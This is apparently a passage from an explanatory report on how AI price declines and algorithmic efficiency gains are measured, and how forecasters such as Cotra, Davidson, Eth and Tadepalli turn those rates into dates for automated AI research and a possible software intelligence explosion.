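Weighting by tokens also gives cheap models more influence than weighting by spending would. If customers buy 900 million tokens from one model at $0.10 per million and 100 million from another at $10 per million, the cheaper model has 90% of the tokens but only 8% of the revenue. If cheap models' prices for a given capability fell fastest, weighting by spending would give a slower rate than Zhu's 21-fold.

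The OECD has published an index that covers more kinds of AI model, such as those that produce images, and is weighted by assumed demand. Zhu reports that it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold per year. No unweighted version is available for comparison.

### When spending moves to newer models

The median price of models on the market fell from about $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the best capability available in 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant over 2025 because they moved to better models. The ten most used models in December 2025 had a combined market share of only 20% four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

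Suppose a company spent $1 million in 2023 on work that the best model of that year could do. Two years later the same work costs $1,000, and the company spends the other $999,000 on new work that needs a better model. If the price of the old capability falls another tenfold over the next year, the company saves $900, or less than 0.1% of its bill. A study that tracks the old capability will still report a tenfold gain, although the weight given to that capability should have fallen along with its share of spending.

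The cost of running whichever model had the top score on a benchmark rose instead, by an estimated factor of 3 to 18 each year according to *The Price of Progress*, because the leading models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Adjusting for the cost of running each model roughly halved the rate of improvement on the science questions. The adjustment made much less difference on the software and mathematics benchmarks, where the leading scores rose 12 to 14% faster than the adjusted ones.

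An old capability still has value after it becomes cheaper. New work may be worth doing because the old work no longer takes up the budget, and many customers do not need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much less capable ones. Even at the 90th percentile of use, ranked by model capability, customers were buying models well below the best on sale.

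Which average is right also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is that a 1% lower price from one seller of a model raised use of that seller's version by slightly more than 1%. Spending on it therefore stayed roughly constant, which is close to the case in which a weighted geometric mean gives the correct overall rate. But the estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between sellers of the same model, so it does not show how much more AI people will use over several years if all of it becomes cheaper.

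## How forecasters use the estimates

To predict when AI will gain new abilities, forecasters usually rely on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, a model trained with 10^26 operations, using methods five times as efficient as those of 2023, has an effective compute of 5 × 10^26 operations in 2023 terms.

### From a rate to a date

Growth rates multiply in the same way. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that errors in the three factors also compound.

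Suppose a system that can do some job needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest model. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is ln(1,000,000) / ln(g) years. The table uses 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute, a recent estimate from Epoch AI.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Wait if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Wait if physical compute stays fixed |
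|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 9.0 years | 53 years |
| 2-fold | 7.0 years | 20 years |
| 3-fold | 5.8 years | 13 years |
| 10-fold | 3.9 years | 6 years |
| 50-fold | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |

The rows from 2-fold to 50-fold span the range that Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers 80% likely. That range moves the date by about four years while physical compute grows quickly, but would move it by more than sixteen years if compute stopped growing.

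The forecaster also has to decide how much effective compute the job needs. The AI Futures Model, for example, forecasts when AI will be so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the model sets the effective compute this requires from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

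### Cotra's discount

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. She estimated the training compute that a transformative AI system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and projected when developers could afford it. Her central date was around 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasoning about algorithms at length. She started from Hernandez and Brown's figures, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months for image classification and every 13 months for integer programming. She also had a summary of Grace's survey that put halving times between 13 and 36 months. She then assumed slower progress than in image classification, about 30% a year, or a halving time of a little over two and a half years.

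Cotra gave two reasons for this discount. First, the measured tasks were narrow and had simple benchmarks that large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody could work directly on a transformative system, because none existed, so any efficiency gains would have to carry over from work on other tasks. Second, such a system might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra was correcting for a selection effect but had no data on its size. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

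Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms improve about threefold a year, a 200% increase. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference from the earlier estimate to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target by 2019, with faster progress on harder targets. However, Erdil and Besiroglu found fast progress near AlexNet's accuracy too.

The 3-fold rate does not refute Cotra's argument either, because it comes from losses on standard text collections, which are also well-defined benchmarks on which many groups try to improve results. Her reasoning about the direction of the bias could be right even though 30% was too low.

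The low estimate of algorithmic progress had a large effect on the forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on hers, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the original growth rate in Davidson's model at 2.5-fold and the actual rate at about 12-fold. The error about algorithms explains roughly three quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings, on the first set of figures and half on the second. Underestimated growth in physical compute explains most of the rest.

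### How the dates moved

In Davidson's model, AI can speed up research before it can do all the research itself, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into the model in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

*Takeoff speeds update* tests two changes to a model that originally put full automation of the economy in 2040. Faster growth in effective compute alone moves the date to late 2034. The second change is to assume that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the estimate of the compute needed for full automation. This alone moves the date to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028. The rough judgement about 2024 systems therefore affected the date slightly more than the growth rate did.

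In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research would be transformative by itself. In January 2026, she predicted that the best models would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, a new model's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. She put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at around 10%, and wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend that could rule it out.

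### What a doubling of research effort buys

If AI does the research, a more efficient AI can do more of it on the same computers. But each further improvement is usually harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the effect of efficiency gains with the example of an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the system.

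| | Papers needed for successive doublings | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of papers needed grows by less than the number of copies writing them.

Eth and Davidson summarize the balance in one number, the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7 that is 35% longer, with r = 1 the doubling time is constant, and with r = 3 it is 37% shorter. Even with r below 1, progress can be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, r = 0.7 would give about a 30-fold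 improvement in the first year.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every year, r is 2. An error in the measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore causes a proportional error in r.

For computer vision, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate uses the number of people publishing in the field as its measure of research effort, which ignores changes in their ability and resources. It also covers only savings in training compute, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute each one uses once trained. Eth and Davidson argue that training efficiency and running efficiency grow at similar rates, and conclude that r is probably above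 1.

### Capability and efficiency

Forecasters who measure AI progress with a single number treat many weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match a leading AI researcher, and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks, so doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

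An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labor does not grow.

The table shows how Tadepalli weights the four estimates behind the rate of 2.5-fold a year. The third column gives the natural logarithm of the yearly factor.

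| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | Continuous rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on science questions, hardware removed | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Language-model innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1 |

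The price estimate gets half the weight because it is the only one about running models. The other estimates cover longer periods and count operations directly.

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading laboratories. That number has grown at a continuous rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an estimate for efficiency returns of 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This would make each doubling only about 4% faster than the last under Eth and Davidson's formula.

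To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from more compute, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, producing an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

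Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The central value of 1.07 is sensitive to the choice of estimate. Without the filter for best-value models, the price estimate in *The Price of Progress* falls from 3.2 to 0.85. Using 0.85 in the pool lowers efficiency returns to about 0.3, below the lower end of Tadepalli's interval. Using Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year would raise them to 2.7, although that guess is for training.

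The estimated returns also depend on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli notes that counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth rate of research effort to 1.15, which would put the returns at 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only 23% a year, which would put the returns above 4. The main calculation also mixes populations by comparing price declines for open-weight models with staff growth at companies such as OpenAI.

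### Choosing tasks to suit the forecast

Published estimates of the returns also differ by field. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.3 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. A forecaster who chose chess for its long record would expect progress to slow down, while one who chose language models would expect it to accelerate.

A feedback model should use the tasks that AI researchers do, weighted by the time or compute they take. Graduate-level science questions are a poor substitute. Benchmarks that ask AI agents to improve training algorithms are closer, but METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) points out that their problems often differ from frontier research. An agent that solves many textbook problems might still be unable to improve a leading laboratory's highly optimized code.

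Anthropic has a more suitable list of tasks. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only totals, so outsiders cannot use the list to measure progress task by task. To calculate an efficiency rate, the company would also have to record each year how much compute AI uses for a fixed set of those tasks.

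Economic forecasters need estimates of what it costs to complete the work people pay for, weighted by how much they spend on it. Genewein and colleagues combine a 3-fold yearly gain in running efficiency with cheaper hardware, and assume that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least 4-fold a year. At 4-fold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the cost instead fell 1.7-fold a year, the rate Zhu found for the price of a given capability across the market, the same job would cost about $5 million after ten years.

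Catch-up progress is the right measure for forecasting how a capability spreads. Suppose the first model that could help someone make a biological weapon took 100 times the training compute available to a small group. If catch-up progress were 3-fold a year, the group could train an equivalent model after about four years. At the rates MIRI reports, it would take about 20 months (16-fold a year) or 13 months (60-fold a year).

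A commenter objected that MIRI's estimate includes wasteful early models, which is a good reason not to use it to measure improvements in methods. But a forecast of how a capability spreads should include those models, because the delay before other groups match the capability starts when the first model appears, however inefficient it was. The forecast should also include the reduction in compute from imitating a larger model, if the group catching up can get that model's outputs.

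Forecasts of the most capable models can be wrong if they rely on catch-up rates. Ho notes in Epoch AI's article that a laboratory can use distillation to reproduce an existing ability with less compute, but not to surpass its best model with the same compute. Counting that saving as effective compute would make the forecast date too early.

### Why past rates may not continue

Multiplying compute by efficiency treats the two as independent. If compute stopped growing, the added gains from scale-dependent innovations would stop too, and the waits in the last column of the first table would be too short. Whitfill and colleagues model another connection, in which algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

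Ho thinks these limits make such an explosion less likely, even though his higher estimate of progress, taken alone, would make it more likely. In Epoch AI's article, he still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude within a year of AI research being automated. Automated researchers might find methods that help without more compute, and better training data may depend less on scale.

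Past progress also relied on a rapidly growing workforce. With returns to research effort of 1.07, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year while research effort grows 2.4-fold. If effort grew by only 20% a year, efficiency would eventually improve by about 22% a year. AI could instead raise the rate by adding far more research effort than companies could hire, and the historical rate is little help in predicting that effect.

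The record of Bio Anchors is some evidence for extrapolation. Cotra bet that AI would improve fairly smoothly as effective compute grew, and according to Astral Codex Ten, this has mostly held. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized it for using single, fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute instead of ranges that could change over time.
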